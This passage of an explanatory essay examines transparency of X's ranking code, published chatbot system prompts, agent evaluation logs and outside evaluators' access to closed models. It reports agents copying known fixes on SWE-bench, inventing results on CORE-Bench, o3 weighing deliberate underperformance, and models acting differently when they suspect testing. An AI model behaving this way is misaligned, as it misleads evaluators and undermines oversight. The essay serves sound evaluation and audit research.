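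A like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1, a reply for 13.5 and a reply that the post's author engaged with for 75. (*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) equates a reply with 27 retweets, but by these weights it equals 27 likes.) If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of replying, those two actions add 0.0335 to the post's score. A post with a 1% chance of each gets 0.14, about four times as much, although the user is less likely to like it.

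Outsiders also found that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned against assuming that these posts therefore reached two to four times as many people. A higher score changes who sees a post and who responds to it, and those responses change later scores, so only Twitter could measure the overall effect.

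Readers of Twitter's published code found a section for internal experiments. It labelled posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, and by prominent Democrats and Republicans, and sent statistics about them to the system Twitter had used to decide whether to launch new features. Messing found this consistent with reports that engineers worried about how their changes affected Musk's own experience. The code was evidence that Twitter measured how these posts performed, but not that it boosted Musk's. Twitter soon removed the code.

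Some readers misread the code. Early on, some claimed that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, but Messing traced the relevant lines to Spaces, Twitter's audio product. Others said they had found the ranking parameters when they were looking at settings for search.

Nobody outside Twitter could run the system to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular user, because Twitter withheld the trained models and the data on users' behaviour. Narayanan thought privacy required this. Twitter suggested training the models on simulated data instead, which is good practice for engineers but reveals little about the real feed, because the real models learn what to recommend from real users. Narayanan's rule of thumb is that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Testing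 the live feed from outside had also become harder, since Twitter had recently raised the price of the data researchers needed to $500,000 a year.

### Following one post through the code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the same repository after a large update in September 2025. It had grown to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they began with the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. They recorded a "dead-end" wherever running code depended on something X had not released.

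One of their examples is a reply written by a paying subscriber, which the system might show to a user who doesn't follow the author. The reply must be less than 48 hours old. A reader can be fairly sure of this rule because both it and the 48-hour limit are in the code. The system then multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, leaving 56% of the original. The reader knows that the system makes these reductions but not how large they are in practice, because X can override both numbers on its servers. The original score comes from a model that wasn't released. It also depends on 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the public code, which would give every post the same score if X used those values.

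Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, and the parts that most affect what users see were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the 2023 code contained explicit boosts for paying subscribers, such as "multiply by four", that anyone could read. By 2025 those boosts were gone or sat in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the post author's subscriber status as an input. The model might have learned to favour subscribers or to penalise them, and the code would look the same either way. To find out, a researcher would need to run the model on the same posts with the subscriber status switched on and off.

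X had also left three parts of the 2023 system in the repository, with 36 references to settings that no longer existed anywhere in it. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported some of this old code as still in use if they hadn't checked whether the current feed used it.

The 2025 code can also attach 13 labels from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, to every post. One label gives the post's political leaning. A comment in the code says this label is used only for statistics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can also log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user sees, under that user's ID. Logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turned it on or whether other systems, such as advertising, use the results.

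### X's releases in 2026

X published a rewritten system on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation, X (2026) says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model based on Grok now predicts what users will do from what they have done before. This simplifies the code but leaves less for outsiders to find there. For this reason, Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the release less transparent than it first appeared. Researchers made a similar complaint in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

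X partly answered them on 15 May, when it added a small trained ranking model and a program that runs it from start to finish. Outsiders can now make up a user's history, change one detail and see how the ranking changes. But the model has only two layers, and X calls it a "mini" version, so it may rank posts differently from the model used for the real feed. The update also included software for classifying posts and placing advertisements.

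In August X also released its filtering code and a tool that shows users how the ranking system has treated their account and posts. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that users need at least ten posts in the past month to use the tool. X published ranking weights the same month. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weight for a reply had dropped from 13.5 to 5. In the example above, this would cut the second post's lead from about four times the first post's score to about twice, if a like still counts for 0.5. The study used published code to rebuild the 2023 ranking system and examine how misinformation spreads, then tried the new weights in the same reconstruction. Its results apply to X only as far as the reconstruction behaves like the real system.

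Tests of the live feed can find effects that nobody wrote into the code. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's For You feed with the chronological feed for the same users. The algorithm increased the share of right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users and reduced the share of left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. This is strong evidence of a skew, but the cause could be how X finds candidate posts, the ranking weights or what the model has learned about its users. Code helps researchers narrow down the cause by showing where a skew could enter and which settings they would need to ask for.

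### System prompts

A system prompt is easier to read than code because it is mostly ordinary language. Nobel and colleagues report that Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts and xAI publishes Grok's, while OpenAI and Google generally keep theirs private. They also blame Google's prompts, which the public could not see, for the pictures of multiracial Nazis that an early version of Gemini drew.

In 2025, xAI's system prompt for Grok included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Because the prompt was public, people could compare it with Grok's behavior and identify that instruction as a possible cause.

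The timing makes that sentence a plausible cause but doesn't prove it. The instruction called for substantiated claims, and "MechaHitler" plainly isn't one, so another model might have followed the same instruction without producing such output. xAI could also have changed something else that week. Researchers could test the explanation by putting the same questions to the same model many times, with and without the sentence. They could do this with the weights, or with less certainty through an API that let them write their own system prompt for that version of the model.

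Publishing a chatbot's prompt also doesn't reveal the prompts the company uses elsewhere. The code X released in 2025 included filters that act on Grok's labels for spam and violent posts, but not the prompts that produced those labels. Bekavac and Mayer point out that even with the prompts and Grok's weights, an auditor who reran the model might get a different label for the same post. Anyone investigating why X hid a post would therefore need the label X stored at the time.

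### Whether the published version is the one in use

xAI's public prompt is a text file, and nothing in the file shows that xAI's servers use it. A company could run a different version for some users, add further instructions automatically, or change the live prompt and update the file later. Asking the chatbot to recite its prompt is a weak check, since the model may leave parts out or make them up.

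Code on a company's servers has the same problem, even if nobody intends to deceive. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to the repository they studied since its first release, so the published code has probably been out of date most of the time.

In July 2026, Musk said X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and that outside reviewers would confirm that the published code was the code in use (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). This could work if the reviewers can inspect X's servers and return after updates. Pensler mentions that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but that doesn't establish that X runs it.

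Software that runs on the user's own computer is easier to check. In July 2026 users discovered that xAI's command-line tool for Grok could upload the whole directory where they ran it to the company's cloud storage. One person reported that it had uploaded their SSH keys, a password database and personal photos (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's code. Users can now build the tool from that code and watch what it sends, so they don't have to trust xAI about which version they have. They still have to trust Musk's promise that the company would delete the files it had already collected.

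### Filters that people might evade

Companies often withhold the code for safety filters because people could use it to evade the filters. In 2023 Twitter withheld even the training code for most of its classifiers of rule-breaking posts, and Messing thought that some of the details it did publish might help scammers. Narayanan replied that platforms can detect manipulation and make their systems harder to game, but conceded that this would be difficult for Twitter after it had let so many engineers go. His reply is more convincing for ranking than for filters, since a spam filter that works partly because spammers don't know its rules gets worse when the company publishes them.

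Keeping everything secret can also let mistakes go unnoticed, because platforms increasingly reduce the reach of borderline posts without telling the people who wrote them. A company could publish what each filter is for, how often it acts and how often it is wrong, and show the exact rules and thresholds only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request non-public data from large platforms, and Bekavac and Mayer think this may extend to code. Auditors with that access could also judge whether a company is withholding a component for security or to protect a trade secret, which outsiders can't tell from the public code.

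## Evaluation logs: checking what a score means

An evaluation log records what happened when a particular model took a test, while evaluation code sets out how the test works. Logs are most useful for testing agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most benchmarks reduce all those steps to a pass or a fail, so an agent that works out how to fix a bug can get the same score as one that finds someone else's fix and copies it.

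### The parts of a log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. Some inputs come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts and feeds the results back to it.

| Part | What it records | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Instructions, rules, available tools, system prompt, starting files | Was the task clear and possible? Did the agent know the rules? |
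| Execution loop | The model's reasoning, tool calls, results and errors at each step, until it stops or hits a limit | How did the agent reach its answer? Did a tool break? Did the agent do any damage? |
| Submission and grading | The final answer, the grader's instructions and the grader's decision | Was the grade right? |

Many questions need more than one part of the log. For example, whether an agent cheated by searching the web depends on the rules it was given, so a reviewer needs the inputs as well as the steps. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the company hosting the model may each add to them. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' posted logs that they ran it without, since the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting.

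### What a score can get wrong

Kirgis and colleagues give examples where each of three common assumptions about a benchmark score fails: that it reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will work safely.

Shortcuts make a score overstate ability, and faulty tests usually make it understate ability. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by 17%.

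An accurate score can still be a poor guide to how useful an agent is. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took agents' fixes from SWE-bench Verified runs that the research group Epoch AI had stored. METR paid maintainers of open-source software to review these fixes along with the original human ones. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the agents' fixes that had passed the tests, often because the code was hard to read or ignored the project's standards. METR needed only the stored submissions and did not have to run the agents again.

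A score can hide harmful actions. A coding agent that makes a typo and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both get zero, although the second mistake is far more serious. An agent can also do damage while reaching a correct answer.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. They are answering the objection that only results matter, so an agent that finds a clever shortcut deserves its pass. Their argument is strong for a programming test in which the agent copies a fix written later, since programmers at work can't copy a fix that doesn't exist yet. It is weaker for hacking tests, because real attackers do look things up. In one such test, CAISI lets agents download the target program's source code but not search for a ready-made attack.

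### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug that someone has since fixed in an open-source program. The agent gets the code from before the fix and passes if its changes make a set of tests succeed. The code comes in a repository that also stores a history of changes. In 2025, users of the benchmark reported that this history included changes made after the bug report. Some agents had looked through the history, where they could find the fix they were supposed to write.

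The maintainers corrected the test environments, but this didn't show how many earlier scores the leak had inflated. The benchmark's public repository already held logs for the systems on its leaderboard. As CAISI points out, outsiders could therefore assess the leak's effect on those results. They didn't have to ask the developers for anything or pay to rerun the agents. CAISI also searched its own logs and found some runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed later changes, but none in which it had viewed the fix for the bug it was working on.

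Public logs had not prevented the problem. The maintainers said they had read many of them without noticing the loophole, which only recent models seemed to use. The logs became much more useful once people knew what to search for.

The same leak affected IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a family of open-weight coding models. IQuestLab first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It also published the complete test logs, where readers noticed that the model had been looking at later changes. According to aicybr's review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated test environments that still contained the leak. It reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, a difference of 26 tasks out of 500. Without the logs, outsiders could have found the error only by running the test themselves, and even then they might not have known why their score was lower.

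A log can show that an agent saw the fix, but not that the agent would have failed without it. Measuring the effect on the score takes a second run with the leak removed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) makes this comparison for SWE-Bench-Pro, a related benchmark with the same flaw. GPT-5.4 opened the change containing the fix in 5.33% of tasks, but its score fell by only 3.32 points when the leak was removed. It would probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 opened the fix in 4.67% of tasks, but its score fell by 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. Part of that drop may be chance variation between runs, or Opus may have seen fixes through commands that the count left out. Most other models' scores barely changed, so the leak had also distorted the ranking.

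Correcting one version of a benchmark does not correct the others. In the multilingual version of SWE-bench, the software that built the test environments removed later changes from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on 300 of these tasks before and after a full clean-up. None scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.

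Agents can also find the fixes online. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, used an automated log reader and found that Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the published fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the repository's history in 9%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch prevents both by deleting later history and cutting off network access. CAISI has also moved its coding tests offline.

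### Reading the logs of many benchmarks

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made searching the logs part of the evaluation from the start in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total, and published all the logs. They then examined 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour that a researcher has described.

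In eight identified cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, an agent came across the benchmark's own answers online. In some of these, the agent recognized the answers and continued without using them. On CORE-Bench, some agents that couldn't get a paper's code to run typed in plausible results instead.

The logs also showed many failures that were not clearly the model's fault. Agents ran into obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing software package in 56% of failed AssistantBench tasks, 44% of failed tasks on SciCode (a scientific programming test) and 40% on CORE-Bench. Obstacles were much rarer in successful runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, at 2% and 11%. These obstacles probably lowered the scores, but Kapoor and colleagues could not say by how much. An agent that got past a crashed browser might still have failed at the next step.

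They looked separately at τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. The benchmark scores such mistakes like any other failure, but for an airline they would be worse than the agent giving up.

While reading these logs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that the scaffold, which came from the benchmark's official repository, gave the agents worked examples from the test itself. They discarded the scores from these runs, which had cost about $1,000. The agents' expensive mistakes are still evidence of weakness, since seeing test examples should have made the tasks easier.

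### A score that was too low

Some of the same researchers later found a different problem with τ-Bench Airline. Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models with a simple scaffold and measured how reliably each one succeeded, using a score called pass^5. This is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, averaged over all the tasks. If the agent tries task i a total of nᵢ times and succeeds cᵢ times, the estimate for T tasks is:

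pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

Here C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. The measure is strict, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would score about 59%.

The logs revealed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading, including one in which the grader marked correct actions as wrong because of a mismatch in data types. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the faulty tasks made up half the test, the agents must have averaged only 1.6% on them.

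This correction may be too generous. The researchers started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and their automated check considered only failed runs, so they would have missed any fault that let a wrong answer pass. Discarding a task that was merely difficult would also have raised the average. However, a team at Amazon had separately checked the same tasks by hand and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. The agreement is good evidence that many of the tasks are faulty, though the exact number is uncertain.

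The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar pass^5 scores, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to know about the difference.

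If a test measures a harmful ability, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high. Kirgis and colleagues describe a hacking evaluation in which UK AISI found that it was underestimating models because some had refused the tasks and the grader counted each refusal as a failure. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models lacked a skill they might have used if asked differently.

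### How far to trust automated readers

People cannot read most logs in full, because a single task can now take an agent 100 million tokens or more. Reviewers increasingly rely on language models to read the logs, but these models make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of 31 to 49 flags from Docent, one such tool, on each of three benchmarks and found that 87% to 100% were correct. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, which would have required reading the logs it had not flagged.

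*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) measured both kinds of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched logs for four kinds of flaw, then people checked 742 of the results. The reviewers checked flagged logs more often than others, and the percentages below are adjusted for this.

| Flaw in the test | Logs in the human check | Real cases GPT-5.4 found | Real cases Sonnet 4.6 found | GPT-5.4 flags that were right | Sonnet 4.6 flags that were right |
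|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 333 | 70% | 42% | 39% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 25% | 45% | 37% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 79 | 93% | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 167 | 74% | 17% | 16% | 12% |

False alarms are common partly because real flaws are rare. The results imply that about 3% of the logs involved a broken tool. In 1,000 logs like these, GPT-5.4 would correctly flag about 22 of the 30 that involved a broken tool. It would also flag about 107 of the other 970, because it wrongly flags 11% of sound logs. Someone would have to read all 129 flagged logs to find the 22 with a broken tool.

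Many of the errors came from missing context. The automated readers flagged CORE-Bench because software packages were not installed, although installing them is part of the test. GPT-5.4 also flagged ordinary back-and-forth with a simulated customer as an information leak. CAISI found that its own automated readers improved when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It also combines the judgments of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes.

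The human labels in Mohl and colleagues' study are also imperfect. The reviewers could see what the models had flagged, which may have influenced them, and they often disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Only ten of the logs they checked had a confirmed tool failure, so the percentages for that row are very rough.

Even so, the automated readers found real problems. In some CORE-Bench tasks, the code the agent was supposed to run contained the answer. In others, the grader rejected "light blue" as the colour of a line because the official answer was "blue". The readers also found that Sonnet 4.6 had copied a fix from the repository's history in SWE-bench Verified, so the copy of the benchmark used in this 2026 study still had the leak.

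Using such a reader to show that a benchmark is sound is harder. Suppose reviewers want to be 95% sure that a flaw affects fewer than 5% of runs, and the reader finds no cases. The formula for sampling a model's rare answers gives the number of logs needed, with p equal to 5% times s, the share of real cases that the reader catches. If s is 80%, as Mohl and colleagues assume for human reviewers, 74 logs are enough. If s is 50%, it takes 119, and if s is 17%, as it was for Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools, it takes 351. Reviewers also need a reasonable estimate of s for the benchmark in question, because the study found that performance varied greatly between benchmarks.

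Once people know exactly what an agent might do wrong, an ordinary program can often search for it. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), a large collection of coding logs, used one to examine every command and remove runs in which an agent had looked for solutions in the repository's history. This kind of search takes little computing power, but it finds only what its programmers thought to look for.

### Publishing scores alone, or hiding the reasoning

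If a developer publishes only a single score, outsiders can't tell which tasks the model passed, let alone how. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks. Outsiders can use a list like this to find tasks that strong models fail more often than weak ones, which Kirgis and colleagues treated as a clue that a task was faulty. But outsiders would still need the logs to find out what was wrong with the task.

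Summaries of logs may also leave out too much. Mohl and colleagues describe tests of BenchGuard, an automated tool for auditing benchmarks. On one science benchmark, a model found 91.7% of known faults when given full logs, up from 83.3% without them. On another, where only summaries were available, the benefit was inconsistent.

Some developers share the agent's actions but hide its chain of thought. Outsiders can still detect many shortcuts from the actions. In the SWE-bench case, the commands showed which agents had opened the later changes. Working out what an agent was trying to do is much harder. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately giving wrong answers to avoid seeming too capable, then answered honestly. Without the reasoning, that run would look exactly like one in which o3 never considered doing so.

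The reasoning is also an incomplete record. In Google's training accident, more than a third of the shortcuts the affected model took were missing from its reasoning. So although bad intent in a chain of thought is strong evidence of a problem, its absence is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### What publishing logs costs

Evaluation logs contain the test questions and often the correct answers, which may end up in the training data of later models. A log from a hacking test can be dangerous, since a successful run is a worked example of an attack. Logs may also include people's names, messages and payment details if the agent browses real websites or handles real requests, though privacy is less of a problem when the customers are simulated.

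Competitors can also use logs to train their models. *Open-SWE-Traces* contains 207,489 logs published for training other models, and about half include the reasoning of the model MiniMax-M2.5. A company that has spent heavily on teaching its model to reason may not want to give rivals similar logs.

CAISI suggests several compromises. Evaluators can publish logs for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest of the test private. They can share the official solutions only on request, or protect them from programs that collect training data. If the logs must stay private, evaluators can at least publish the test settings and explain how they checked for cheating. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the logs.

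A subset of the logs is good for finding common problems. If a flaw affects 5% of tasks, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one affected task. If it affects 0.5%, the chance is only about 22%. These odds apply only if the sample is random. A developer that chose which logs to publish after seeing the results could leave out the embarrassing ones.

Removing sensitive details can make a log much less useful. Without the official answer, a reviewer may not be able to tell that the grader was wrong. In τ-Bench Airline, 17 of the 25 faults would have been hard to spot without the airline's policy or the simulated customer's instructions. Controlled access avoids this by giving a few trusted reviewers the full log. It also suits hazardous tests, where even a small public sample could do harm, but everyone else then has to rely on those reviewers.

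Publishing only the settings gives the most protection but tells outsiders the least. The settings could have shown that IQuestLab used an old version of the test environment, but only readers who already knew about the leak would have seen why that mattered. CAISI's advice also applies to its own private tests, such as PortBench, on which DeepSeek's V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6. Logs from a random sample of PortBench tasks would let outsiders check whether V4 Pro failed to write working code or ran into a fault in the test.

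## Access without publication: what outside researchers and evaluators are given

A developer can give outsiders controlled access to any artifact. It might let them query a model, read transcripts or search a dataset while it keeps the only copy. Outsiders who study closed models mostly get such access by applying to a researcher programme, testing a model under contract before release, or investigating after something has gone wrong.

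| | Researcher programme | Contracted evaluation | Investigation after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders get | Credit for querying public models | Queries to unreleased versions, sometimes with raw chains of thought and weaker safeguards; some internal results | Logs of the incident with raw chains of thought; interviews with staff |
| Who gets it | Applicants the company approves | A few organisations the company chooses | Investigators the company invites |
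| For how long | Up to 12 months at OpenAI | Often about a week, and apparently never more than 20 working days | Six days on site in METR's 2026 investigation at OpenAI |
| Who controls publication | The researcher, within the company's policies | OpenAI must approve, under its published contract terms | OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report |

Outsiders don't normally receive weights, training data or training code through any of these channels.

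### Credits for researchers who apply

As of mid-2026, OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models. It reviews applications quarterly, and the credits expire after a year. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar programme for safety and alignment research. Successful applicants usually get $1,000. Anthropic decides on applications monthly and doesn't explain rejections. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week.

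The agent runs on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard cost about $1.84 each on average, so a $1,000 grant would pay for roughly 540 of them. That is enough for a small study, but the grant gives researchers no access that a paying customer lacks. OpenAI lists interpretability among its topics of interest, although credits for queries don't let anyone see a model's activations. Anthropic excludes non-public models, which it reserves for a very limited number of testing partners.

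Neither programme exempts researchers from its company's usage rules. This is a problem for anyone who studies safeguards, because testing one means sending requests that should trigger it. Anthropic still enforces its rules when too many of an account's prompts break them. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask for an exemption through that person, and people who study jailbreaks can apply to a bug bounty programme. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to file an appeal. Anthropic's exemption favours people the company already knows, so a critic with no contacts there can test its models less freely.

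### Testing a model before release

Contracted evaluators get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that those testing GPT-5 could use early checkpoints and see some of the company's own test results. Evaluators testing for biological and cyber risks tried the model both with and without its safeguards.

Several organisations could also read the chain of thought, which mattered in a later test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52% of these samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected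 an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. The good result may therefore show only how GPT-5.5 behaves when it thinks someone is checking, which Apollo could not have known from the answers alone.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests. Before it released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this, so over several weeks OpenAI gave reviewers records of the runs and details of the training. It then published which of their recommendations it had followed and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers could find flaws in the experiment, but they had to trust that the records were complete.

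OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or credits, which never depend on the result, though some decline. All assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential, and they require assessors to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, but the approval clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so some assessors may have better terms, and several have published their own reports.

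One excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if it uses only the publicly released version of OpenAI's model. An evaluator whose findings OpenAI blocked could therefore try to reproduce them after launch, but might not be able to repeat the most important tests because the public version has its normal safeguards.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a developer or an attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and trying a million every second would take about 250 years. An examiner with white-box access can use gradients to estimate which changes to the input make the bad behaviour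 more likely, then search in that direction instead of guessing, though the search may still fail.

An evaluator who queries a model needs only one harmful answer to prove that it misbehaves, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. This matters most for evaluations before release, where the developer usually wants to show that something dangerous is absent.

The argument for deeper access has become stronger as models have got better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this experiment,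 because researchers have to edit the model's reasoning while it works.

Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo wants companies to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access as their internal teams, unless the companies can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this rule. The rule is still sensible for tools that a company has already built, but it would let a company that examined its own models less closely give outsiders less access.

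### Model access, information and time

An evaluator with full access to a model may still learn little if the company provides no information about it or allows too little time for testing. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match the levels to the wording of the EU's code of practice.

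| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and to a version without safety training; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 |
| AL2 adds | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; log-probabilities; control over sampling; the filters' responses | Tool configurations and sampling settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 |
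| AL3 adds | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom training objective; full access to filters | Breakdown of datasets; scaffold design; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 |

Each dimension of access affects how useful the others are. Evaluators with only a week can't make much use of hundreds of pages of documentation. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they let evaluators make a precise estimate from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset.

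Companies often give outside evaluators less time than AL1 requires. Anthropic, for example, gave them a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. For internal tests, AL1 requires only a brief statement, such as OpenAI telling METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's own results. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. Companies have also provided parts of AL2 before. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown UK AISI and CAISI how their safeguards work, including known weaknesses and the scores their filters produce. Providing everything in AL2 for one model, with four weeks to use it, would be a much larger commitment.

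Even at AL3, evaluators get a breakdown of the training data but not necessarily the data itself. Without the data, they couldn't repeat the searches for private records or paraphrased test questions that researchers have run on public datasets. None of the levels includes training code or records of rewards, so an evaluator with AL3 access to GPT-5.4 Thinking would have had little chance of discovering that a grader had read its chain of thought.

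In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. This seems to have remained broadly true in May, when Apollo was still asking for activations and for tools that Anthropic used internally. Some outsiders get more than the ability to query a model, since Apollo's experiment on o3 was part of a joint project with OpenAI. Companies could also have run a white-box pilot privately, and the evaluators might not be free to mention it if the companies' contracts are as confidential as OpenAI's.

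### What evaluators and developers ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include relevant information, such as system prompts and known vulnerabilities, and enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says it applies these conditions by asking for versions of models without safety filters or safety training, and by stating in its public report if it thinks its access was inadequate.

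The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the developers' view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It wants outsiders to confirm a company's tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise. It accepts that evaluators who use their own methods need more hands-on access than those who review documents, but it says companies should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights. A company could meet both AEF-1's minimum for access and the Forum's limit on it if everyone agreed on what a test required, so much depends on who decides what a test requires.

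Access agreements also differ in how much control developers have over publication. SecureBio lets developers read a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. OpenAI's published contract terms give the company considerably more control, because they require its written approval for publication.

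OpenAI's playbook mainly covers what a report should contain. Evaluators should state whether they are estimating a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, and should describe the tools and computing budget they used. They should also check whether the model cheated. In METR's tests, GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers discounted the tasks on which it had cheated. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This helps prevent tests from understating its models' abilities, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the method. Under AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, the evaluator chooses the methods.

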